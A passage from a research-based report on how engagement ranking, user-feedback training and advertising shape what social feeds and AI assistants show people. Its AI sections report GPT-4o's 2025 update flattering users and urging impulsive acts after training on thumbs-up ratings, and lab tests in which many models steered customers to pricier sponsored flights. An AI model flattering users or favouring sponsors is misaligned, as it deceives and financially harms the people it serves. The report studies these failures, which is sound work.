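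Participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets in that ranking less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues therefore tried a third ranking, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side remained about as common. Because the test had so few tweets to choose from, it can't show what a platform could achieve by ranking millions of posts this way.

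Participants also rated these feeds at a single moment rather than after weeks of use. They were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) studied tweets that came closer to breaking Twitter's rules without doing so, such as insults and targeted cursing. In Twitter's records for November 2021, such tweets made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. But people with ranked feeds viewed more tweets, so they saw more of these tweets in total. Suppose 2 percent of the tweets in a chronological feed are abusive, and 1.8 percent in a ranked feed. Someone who views 100 tweets a day in the chronological feed sees two abusive ones, while someone who views 130 in the ranked feed sees about 2.3.

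The two Twitter studies are compatible, because an angry tweet about politics need not be abusive. Twitter's ranker may have favored anger while demoting abuse, or abusive tweets may have attracted less engagement, as Törnberg's results for X suggest. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because Twitter's formula included much more than engagement.

A team led by William Brady avoided this problem by writing its own ranking formulas for Bluesky. It recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats for two months around the 2024 US election and gave each person one of three feeds, according to Northwestern IPR's *Detox for Social Media*. The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and toxic political posts. A chronological feed and a redesigned one, called "diversified extremity", exposed people to less of this material without spoiling their experience, according to Northwestern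 University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that engagement ranking itself can increase exposure to toxic content. The study is weaker evidence of what switching feeds would cost a company, because a pleasant experience doesn't guarantee the same viewing time or ad revenue.

### When a chronological feed is worse

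During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, they report that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The users saw less content with slurs or other uncivil language on Facebook, but more untrustworthy content on both platforms.

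The chronological feed did not make both kinds of content rarer, as it should have if engagement ranking simply promoted everything harmful. This is probably because Facebook's ranker also contained quality scores and demotions, which a chronological feed removes along with the engagement predictions. Suppose a video promoting a false cure would be tenth in a chronological feed. Engagement predictions alone would move it up to third, but a demotion for false health claims pushes it down to 30th. Switching to a chronological feed brings the video back up to tenth, even though the switch also removes the engagement predictions that had raised its rank.

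The experiment overlapped with temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique of the study, shows that these changes reduced misinformation in users' feeds. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse by comparison than it would have in an ordinary month.

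An experiment that switches a ranker off can also miss effects that persist afterward. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political opinions more conservative. Among users who started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no statistically significant effect on engagement or political opinions.

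One reason for the difference is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching the ranking off. A long-time user's chronological feed therefore partly reflects what the ranker showed them earlier. Comparing the two feeds, as Milli and colleagues did, may understate how much the ranker has changed what people see.

### A random feed in India

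Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a feed of randomly chosen posts on TipTop, the paper's name for an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform gave this feed to 2 million users and left the ranking unchanged for another 6 million. The main results cover the 231,814 users who actively used the app in Hindi. Kalra focused on toxic posts, especially those that attacked India's Muslim minority.

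| Users' previous exposure to toxic posts | Toxic posts viewed in a month, usual feed | Toxic posts viewed in a month, random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 13 |
| Average of all users | 19 | about 14 |
| Highest | 38 | about 19 |

The random feed reduced exposure to toxic content by 27 percent on average but increased it for people who had previously seen very little. TipTop's ranker had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to others, as one would expect from a personalization loop.

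People with the random feed also viewed 14 percent fewer posts in total. By a rough calculation, about half of the fall in toxic views came from people using the app less and half from a less toxic mix of posts. These users became 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, so toxic shares fell by only 20 percent. Kalra interprets this as evidence that people seek out such posts when the ranker stops supplying them.

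Time on the app fell by 35 percent with the random feed. TipTop lost one rupee of advertising revenue, or about one US cent, for every 2.5 toxic views prevented. But a random feed also takes away the cricket, devotional videos and jokes that a person likes, so much of the lost time may have been unrelated to toxic content.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to measure the effect of removing toxic content while leaving the rest of the feed unchanged. They recruited 742 people in the United States, mostly through Twitter ads that didn't mention toxicity. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments for about half of them, usually within half a second of loading. It hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3, the level at which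 roughly three in ten people would call it toxic.

The extension hid 6.6 percent of the content that the three platforms would have shown, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. The table gives the changes over six weeks, relative to the comparison group.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
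| Ads per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Toxicity of people's own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

The researchers counted any ads that the extension had hidden, so the fall in ads wasn't a side effect of hiding posts. At the average US price in 2022, $6.72 per thousand views, Facebook would have lost about 1.5 cents per person a day, or $5.60 a year. A platform could recover some of this if advertisers paid more to appear in a cleaner feed. The researchers doubt advertisers would pay much more, partly because advertisers often don't know what appears near their ads.

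These estimates are uncertain. The change in Twitter ads was only marginally significant, as was the overall fall in engagement under a more cautious statistical method. In a May 2026 revision of the paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out why toxic posts hold attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for it. Yet participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, which supports Zuckerberg's claim that people engage with some material they say they dislike. They found a post with swearing more entertaining, so toxic content isn't always unpleasant to read.

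The people whose feeds the extension cleaned spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social networks. That is about as much time as Facebook and YouTube together lost. Kalra's survey also found that the users most affected by the random feed moved to other apps. A company that acts alone may therefore lose users to rivals, where some of those users would still see toxic posts.

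### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi and colleagues tested a milder change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Their browser extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts that X sent to a person's "For You" feed and identified the political ones. Depending on the person's experimental group, it then raised or lowered posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party.

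The trial lasted ten days and included 1,256 people in the United States. Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. These people also spent slightly less time on X, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that the downside of changing the ranking varies by platform. They tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranker promoted "bridging" posts, such as those that showed curiosity or compassion, and a second did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and political posts likely to interest both sides, respectively.

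On average, these rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The only ranker that reduced time on X was the one that chose political posts for both sides. X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize the time people spent on its website. It may have been optimized for something else or poorly tuned. In either case, a company in that position could show less hostile content without losing active time.

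The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of that decline. The ranker that demoted insults and outrage caused no significant decline and was one of the two that clearly reduced polarization. Only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly, and all three changes were small.

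### Longer trials and whole platforms

Early trial results can reverse, as they did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking formula. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their six-month trial is better evidence of lasting effects than a trial of ten days or six weeks.

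Companies can run much longer experiments. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, describe one that Twitter began in June 2016. Twitter withheld algorithmic recommendations from a random 1 percent of accounts and compared them with another 4 percent that had them. New accounts could enter the experiment as soon as they joined, so some people in the group without recommendations had never used the ranked feed. That avoids much of the problem that Gauthier and colleagues found with switching a ranker off.

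Even a long experiment can miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the new ranking. A political party has almost no reason to write calmer posts if 1 percent of users see fewer angry ones, but it may change its style if the platform changes every feed, as publishers and parties did in response to Facebook's meaningful social interactions formula. The effects could also spread between users. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones, so other people's feeds might become less toxic too.

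*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate what would happen if every user switched to a chronological feed. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets each on average, but engagement rose in about a third of the simulations, depending mainly on the month. The simulated feed included only accounts the user had previously retweeted, so it was narrower than a real chronological feed.

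Rankers adapt as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a very small change to the feed raised total use by about 2 percent and night-time use by nearly 15 percent in the first week. The increase was unusually large because the recommender adjusted to people's new behavior. The toxicity-hiding extension avoided such adjustments because the platforms' software couldn't detect what it had hidden, so they kept offering equally toxic posts to both groups. This makes the extension experiment easier to interpret but less like a change that a platform would make itself, since the platform's ranker would learn from how people responded.

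### Working with or without the company

An experiment run with a company's help can include millions of people and cover the mobile app. But the company decides which changes to allow and may alter its ranking during the experiment, as Facebook did in 2020. Platforms are also reluctant to run experiments that remove posts someone has judged harmful, because they fear accusations of censorship. This is partly why Kalra tested a random feed instead of one with the toxic posts removed. Kalra's agreement with TipTop kept the company's name secret but did not restrict publication of the results.

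Independent researchers can choose their own treatment, but they usually see only part of what people do. Browser extensions don't work in mobile apps, where most people use social media. Participants in the toxicity experiment said they did about 60 percent of their Twitter browsing and 56 percent of their Facebook browsing on a desktop, so the extension had no effect on the rest. Volunteers also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension used by Stray and colleagues, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Those who left resembled those who stayed, but people willing to install such software may differ from other users.

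### Applying the results to prohibited material

Removing only the posts that break a platform's rules could reduce time spent there much less than hiding everything toxic does, because fewer posts break the rules. Suppose that 0.17 percent of what people see on Facebook breaks its rules, about the rate YouTube reported for its videos in late 2020. The extension hid 4.9 percent of Facebook's content, and time spent there fell by 9.2 percent. If time falls in proportion to the amount hidden, removing the prohibited posts would reduce it by only about 0.3 percent.

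Prohibited posts may not follow that proportion. A few people may watch many of them and leave when they disappear, as some of TipTop's heaviest viewers of toxic content did. Other prohibited posts, such as undisguised spam, probably hold nobody's attention, so a platform would lose nothing by removing them. When a company removes prohibited ads, it loses the advertiser's payment as well as any viewing time. Meta's crackdown on Chinese advertisers is more relevant to ads, but the evidence from it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

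Researchers can't ethically show people extra scams to see whether they click. But a company can introduce a new filter for a random half of its users first, as Nextdoor did with offensive comments, and compare exposure and revenue between the two halves. Meta has tested its penalty bids, which suggests it can already measure this trade-off for prohibited ads.

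## AI assistants in use: user-feedback training and advertising

A social network's feed can only rank what people have posted, but the developer of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT can train it to write whatever users reward. Some assistants now also show ads, which brings the older problems of ad auctions into the same product.

### The components of an assistant

At least seven components can affect what a user sees after asking a question, and a company may set a different target for each.

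| Component | What it does | What the company may optimize or check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Writes the answer | Reward signals, the scores used in training to make some answers more likely and others less |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions that users don't normally see | Tone, caution, compliance with policy |
| Memory | Supplies details from earlier chats | More personal answers, more relevant ads |
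| Search | Finds web pages for the model to draw on | Relevance and quality of sources |
| Ad selection | Chooses an ad to show with the answer | Relevance, bids, clicks, sales |
| Safety filters | Block forbidden requests and keep ads away from some chats | Few violations, few mistaken blocks |
| Launch decision | Determines whether a new version replaces the old one | Test scores, A/B tests, staff judgment |

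Suppose someone with diabetes asks an assistant whether a pill can replace insulin. The model may correctly answer that it can't. But search could still supply the pill seller's website as a source, and the ad system could place the seller's ad under the answer.

Developers sometimes train the ad components separately. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system for conversational ads in which one model determines whether a conversation should trigger an ad and another checks whether a particular ad fits. The developers trained the second model on human-labeled examples, then used reinforcement learning to make it accept fewer irrelevant ads. Compared with prompting GPT-5 to do the same check, this cut the rate of wrongly accepted ads by about 13 percent and the rate of correctly accepted ones by less than 1 percent. But a relevance check alone, like Apple's relevance rule for app store ads,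 wouldn't stop an ad for a fake diabetes cure from appearing in a chat about diabetes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

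This went against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Under the version current that spring, the assistant was not supposed to flatter users or agree with them all the time. This guidance is less absolute than a ban on pornography or scams, because it's hard to say where politeness becomes flattery. But OpenAI described the update's behavior as something the Model Spec "explicitly discourages".

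The reward signals were part of the cause. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up for agreeing with them.

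OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, a user might want to quit a job and put all their savings into a doubtful business. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

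| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Suppose two teams each propose moving 20 percentage points of weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training still favors the candid answer after either change alone, so both pass their tests, but it favors the flattering answer once both are in place. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it calls its account of the cause an early assessment.

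### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI put the update through several checks before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. The small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

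The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question because OpenAI's tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. A model that learned in training to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if its advice has become worse, so the test loses much of its value as an independent check.

After the problem became public, OpenAI concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

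OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It made no commitment to stop training on thumbs-up ratings or to limit their weight.

The incident looks mostly like an accident caused by optimizing for a proxy. OpenAI had no measure of the harm before launch, and within days it withdrew a version that users had seemed to like. But some of its own experts had noticed something wrong, and the company gave more weight to the metrics, so it wasn't purely an accident. Nearly all the public evidence about that decision comes from OpenAI, which has not published the test results or said how many people received harmful advice.

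Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI launched. OpenAI had said that August that it paid attention to whether people came back, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful to them, and that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks.

Return visits are probably a better proxy than time spent, since a person who gets a good answer quickly may leave and come back tomorrow. But someone may also come back because the assistant always agrees with them. A return-visit metric counts both, so a company could truthfully say it doesn't optimize for time spent and still end up rewarding flattery.

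### Meta's click-trained ad writer

GPT-4o learned from several signals, including users' thumbs-ups. Researchers at Meta used a more commercial signal, clicks, to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the method. The researchers first used the past performance of Facebook ads to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to wording that is likely to attract more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scores well.

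In a ten-week A/B test with almost 35,000 advertisers, click rates were 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama than with a model trained to imitate good ads. Advertisers with access to AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, which the researchers took as a sign of satisfaction.

The experiment measured clicks and advertisers' behavior, but not whether the new text was true, whether it broke Meta's rules more often, or whether people who clicked were happy with what they bought. If "reverses diabetes in 45 days" attracts more clicks than "may help with blood sugar", a reward based only on clicks favors the false claim. Advertisers can reject a suggestion, and Meta can filter the output, but a dishonest advertiser has little reason to reject a false claim that sells. This might explain why Meta's software suggested the promise of "a steady weekly income" to Horwitz, though nobody has shown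 that AdLlama or its training method was responsible.

Search advertising can be commercially workable when it optimizes for something other than clicks. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system that writes informative descriptions for search ads instead of titles designed to attract clicks. In an A/B test, the system improved both ad revenue and user experience. Its developers also run the text through a separate risk check with stricter criteria for sensitive categories.

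### OpenAI's promises about ads

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort". In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would introduce them anyway. Internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion for the year, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The first ads appeared in the United States on February 9, for users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription, Go. Within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). By August, OpenAI had expanded them to several other countries.

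OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would be clearly labeled and would not influence answers, and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. OpenAI's FAQ adds that the company doesn't optimize for time spent and puts user trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI defends these promises by saying that the ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, and that by default the model can't see which ad a user has received. Advertisers can't pay to change an answer. Users who dislike ads can pay for a higher tier or accept fewer free messages. OpenAI also argues that ads let it offer better free access to people who can't afford a subscription. In March 2026 it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them.

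Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because a growing advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, whose early privacy promises weakened as its ad business grew. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, so advertising there has an unusually large potential to manipulate them.

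Hitzig's argument is a prediction about incentives, so OpenAI's current technical separation doesn't refute it. The separation also doesn't cover the decision about which model to launch. Suppose OpenAI has two equally helpful candidate models. One usually resolves a question in two answers, while the other asks an extra question and takes three. If ads are equally likely to appear under every answer, the second model creates 50 percent more opportunities to show them. A company that chose between the models by revenue would pick the second, and ads would influence the answers even though no advertiser had changed them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI uses ad revenue in this way, but a promise about what advertisers can do would not rule it out.

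### Selection, billing and pressure to optimize

Advertisers in ChatGPT write "context hints" instead of buying exact keywords. The hints describe conversations where their product might be relevant, and OpenAI's software matches them to chats. If a user has left personalization on, the software may also use past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that OpenAI then runs a second-price auction weighted by relevance.

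OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but a simple version would multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks for a running plan:

| Ad | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $2.00 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Phone contract | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

The phone company wins, although its ad is less relevant. It pays $3.60 per click, the lowest bid that would match the shoe company's score. In February, OpenAI said it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat, and under that rule the shoe company would have won.

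In one type of OpenAI conversion campaign, advertisers pay per click, but the software targets people who are likely to buy. OpenAI's advertiser guide also mentions other billing options for conversion campaigns. Optimizing for purchases has an advantage over optimizing for clicks because it gives less credit to ads that attract only curiosity, but it counts a sale to a defrauded customer the same as a sale to a satisfied one. A fake cure probably sells best to people who have just described their symptoms, so the safety filter has to block the placements that the optimizer would rank highest.

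OpenAI is also under pressure to make its ads work better. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that an advertiser could pay about 26 cents for a click on a ChatGPT ad and get the same rate of return as on Google. One known account paid $1.72. If that price is typical, either prices will have to fall or OpenAI will have to bring advertisers more buyers, perhaps through closer personalization or more persuasive formats, either of which it could adopt without breaking its promise about answers.

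### Repeated changes to the ad rules

The day after the ads appeared, Battelle (2026) noted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since done so and changed some of its other rules.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans | Also some people who aren't logged in |
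| Which ad comes first | The one most relevant to the chat | Relevance and bids both count, among other factors |
| Format | Below the answer | Also image ads while ChatGPT generates a picture |
| Excluded topics | "Sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics |
| Health and finance advertisers | Not mentioned | Some allowed if they meet strict criteria |
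| Influence on answers | None | None |

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI changed its ad acceptance rules four times between March and August. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* that the company was also testing display ads by October.

These changes don't necessarily mean that OpenAI broke a promise. It described the February arrangements as a test and said it would expand them. A pharmacy ad may also be harmless under a general question about sunscreen. But the health rule seems to have narrowed from the topic of health to "personal health", which makes violations harder to identify. An ad that contradicts February's wording may comply with October's.

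### Tests of ChatGPT's ads

SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking search results and ads, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT on July 23, 2026. Deda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that 26 percent of the answers carried an ad. Every ad appeared below the answer.

The figure for healthcare prompts was 29 percent, slightly above the average. In Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with AI-written text, it was under 3 percent. If "health" had its ordinary meaning in OpenAI's February rule, hundreds of these ads violated it. But the prompts were commercial search phrases, not personal accounts of illness, so many of the ads might be acceptable under the October wording. It is also unclear which wording OpenAI was applying in July. The results show that ChatGPT didn't avoid showing ads on health topics in general, but they don't measure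 how often ads appear when somebody describes a frightening symptom.

About one ad in seven was no closer in subject to its prompt than to a randomly chosen one. For example, a question about dating apps produced an ad for a clothing retailer. Such ads break no clear rule, but they suggest that relevance influenced ad selection less than OpenAI's descriptions imply. Perhaps too few relevant advertisers were bidding on those subjects.

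The same study offers some support for OpenAI's promise about answers. Answers listed the advertiser's website as a source in only 3.6 percent of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.4 percent. If companies could buy a recommendation, both figures should have been much higher. The study can't rule out a smaller influence, because it didn't compare these answers with answers to the same prompts when those brands weren't advertising. If a brand would normally appear in 3 percent of answers, for instance, 4.4 percent would be a large increase.

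In a better test, researchers would ask an assistant the same questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and include similar brands that never advertise. They would have to repeat each question many times, because an assistant can give different answers to the same prompt. They could also compare free accounts with paid ones, but any difference might come from the accounts using different models.

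Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied who receives ChatGPT's ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa later discussed who sees the ads in a Brookings Institution article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

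Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by about 18 percent for every additional $10,000 of household income. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They also couldn't tell whether the income pattern came from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's software or differences in the simulated conversations. OpenAI hasn't promised to show ads equally to rich and poor people, so the pattern doesn't contradict a stated policy.

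This audit found fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, while SE Ranking found 26 per 100 prompts. SE Ranking's use of commercial prompts probably explains most of the gap, and neither figure is the rate for ordinary users. Both found that ChatGPT kept its ads clearly separate from its answers.

### Google and Anthropic

Google has mostly extended its existing ad system to AI answers. It can show ads above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. It chooses these ads with the same auctions and signals as other search ads, so an ad may appear beside an AI answer even if the advertiser didn't design a campaign for one. Google has years of experience in restricting health ads, which may help explain the low rate that SE Ranking found. Clear labels matter more for ads inside an AI summary, because they are closer to the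 answer than ads below it.

Google has been more cautious with Gemini, its separate chatbot. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, according to Sharon Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). In March, Search Engine Land reported that Google had not ruled them out.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would remain ad-free. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to keep people talking, though the most helpful conversation may be short. It also said it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a commercial interest in drawing the contrast. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, notes that OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed ads as a threat to chatbots' integrity.

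An ad-free assistant has no ad auction that could conflict with its policies, but conflicting targets still come from user feedback and from the developer's desire for users to subscribe and come back. The GPT-4o update, for example, went wrong nine months before OpenAI announced ads.

### What outsiders can verify

Users can easily see whether an ad has a label, but, as the NYU Stern Center argues, it is much harder for them to tell whether the ad influenced the answer, because they can't inspect the model's training. In laboratory tests, most of 23 models recommended a more expensive sponsored flight when their instructions nudged them to, but this doesn't show that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions.

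| OpenAI's promise | What outsiders can check | What they would need from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads have labels and are separate from answers | Appearance of the ads in a large sample of chats | Little, except for formats still in limited tests |
| Ads don't influence answers | Whether brands appear more often after they start advertising | System prompts, reward signals and the metrics used to approve new models |
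| No ads near sensitive topics | Whether ads appear in simulated sensitive chats | The filter's error rate in real chats |
| Advertisers don't receive conversations | Data that the website sends to other companies | Records of transfers between companies' servers |
| No optimization for time spent | Whether answers become longer or ask more questions | Team goals, A/B test results and staff incentives |

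To test the privacy promise, researchers can record the data that leaves a browser. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) did this for 20 chatbots, using prompts such as "pregnancy test near me", and looked for chat content and users' identities in the traffic. It found that private chat modes substantially reduced tracking by other companies. This method can detect a website sending out a sensitive prompt, but not data that a company later shares from its own servers.

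Outsiders will soon be able to see more of how ChatGPT operates in Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified it as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* explains that from January 2027, OpenAI will have to publish a searchable record of its ads and include its ad system in an assessment of the service's risks. OpenAI will also need an independent audit at least once a year and must give approved researchers access to data, according to Search Engine Journal. The classification doesn't mean OpenAI has done anything wrong.

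A public record will make it much easier to find prohibited ads, though Meta's cleanup in Japan shows that a company can clean up the results regulators are likely to search for. The record won't show whether OpenAI chose a model because it brought in more ad revenue. An auditor could find out by examining records of the metrics behind each launch, if OpenAI keeps them and the auditor asks for them.

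## Laboratory tests: language models given a commercial objective

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT on ad revenue, so researchers give other models a commercial objective and compare the answers. Some put the objective in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, for example by naming sponsors to favor. Others train a model by rewarding it for text that sells. An instruction in a prompt is easy for the company to delete, and an auditor with access to the prompt can read it. Training changes the model itself, so its effects persist in later conversations without any visible instruction.

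*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) was an early test of giving a chatbot a commercial objective through its prompt. It found that telling the chatbot to serve ads while it answered questions lowered its performance by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks. A company that checked only its assistant's general ability might therefore see no problem. Later studies have looked at whether the answers still serve the user.

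### A sponsored flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the job of travel assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favor them. One version read, "Company guidelines recommend that you favour flights from the following sponsoring airlines." A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The researchers chose the airlines at random, so an airline's reputation can't explain a general preference for sponsors.

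Most of the models tended to recommend the sponsored flight, but the rates varied widely. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did when it reasoned step by step before answering. Newer and larger models treated customers much better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family. They treated customers worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, so more capable models don't reliably treat customers better.

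The prompts also told the models to help customers or give them appropriate advice, and recommending a flight that costs twice as much as a similar one does little to help. That weakens one defense of the models that complied, which is that a website may promote its partners, as a human travel agent might. Recommending the more expensive flight contradicts a stated policy only if the company has promised impartial advice, as OpenAI has in effect by saying that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

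When the prompt also told the models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though they seldom stopped entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. A company that adds a rule to a prompt therefore has to test whether the rule works on its model.

### The customer's wealth and the website's commission

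Customers who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon or a senior attorney, got the sponsored recommendation 64 percent of the time on average. Those who seemed poorer, such as a warehouse worker or a single parent, got it 49 percent of the time. The gap was much larger for some models. With reasoning enabled, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 65 percent of the richer customers and 8 percent of the poorer ones.

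The richer customers, however, were traveling for things like a concert or a vacation, while the poorer ones had a relative who needed care or an urgent problem with their apartment. Some models may have been responding to the emergency rather than to income.

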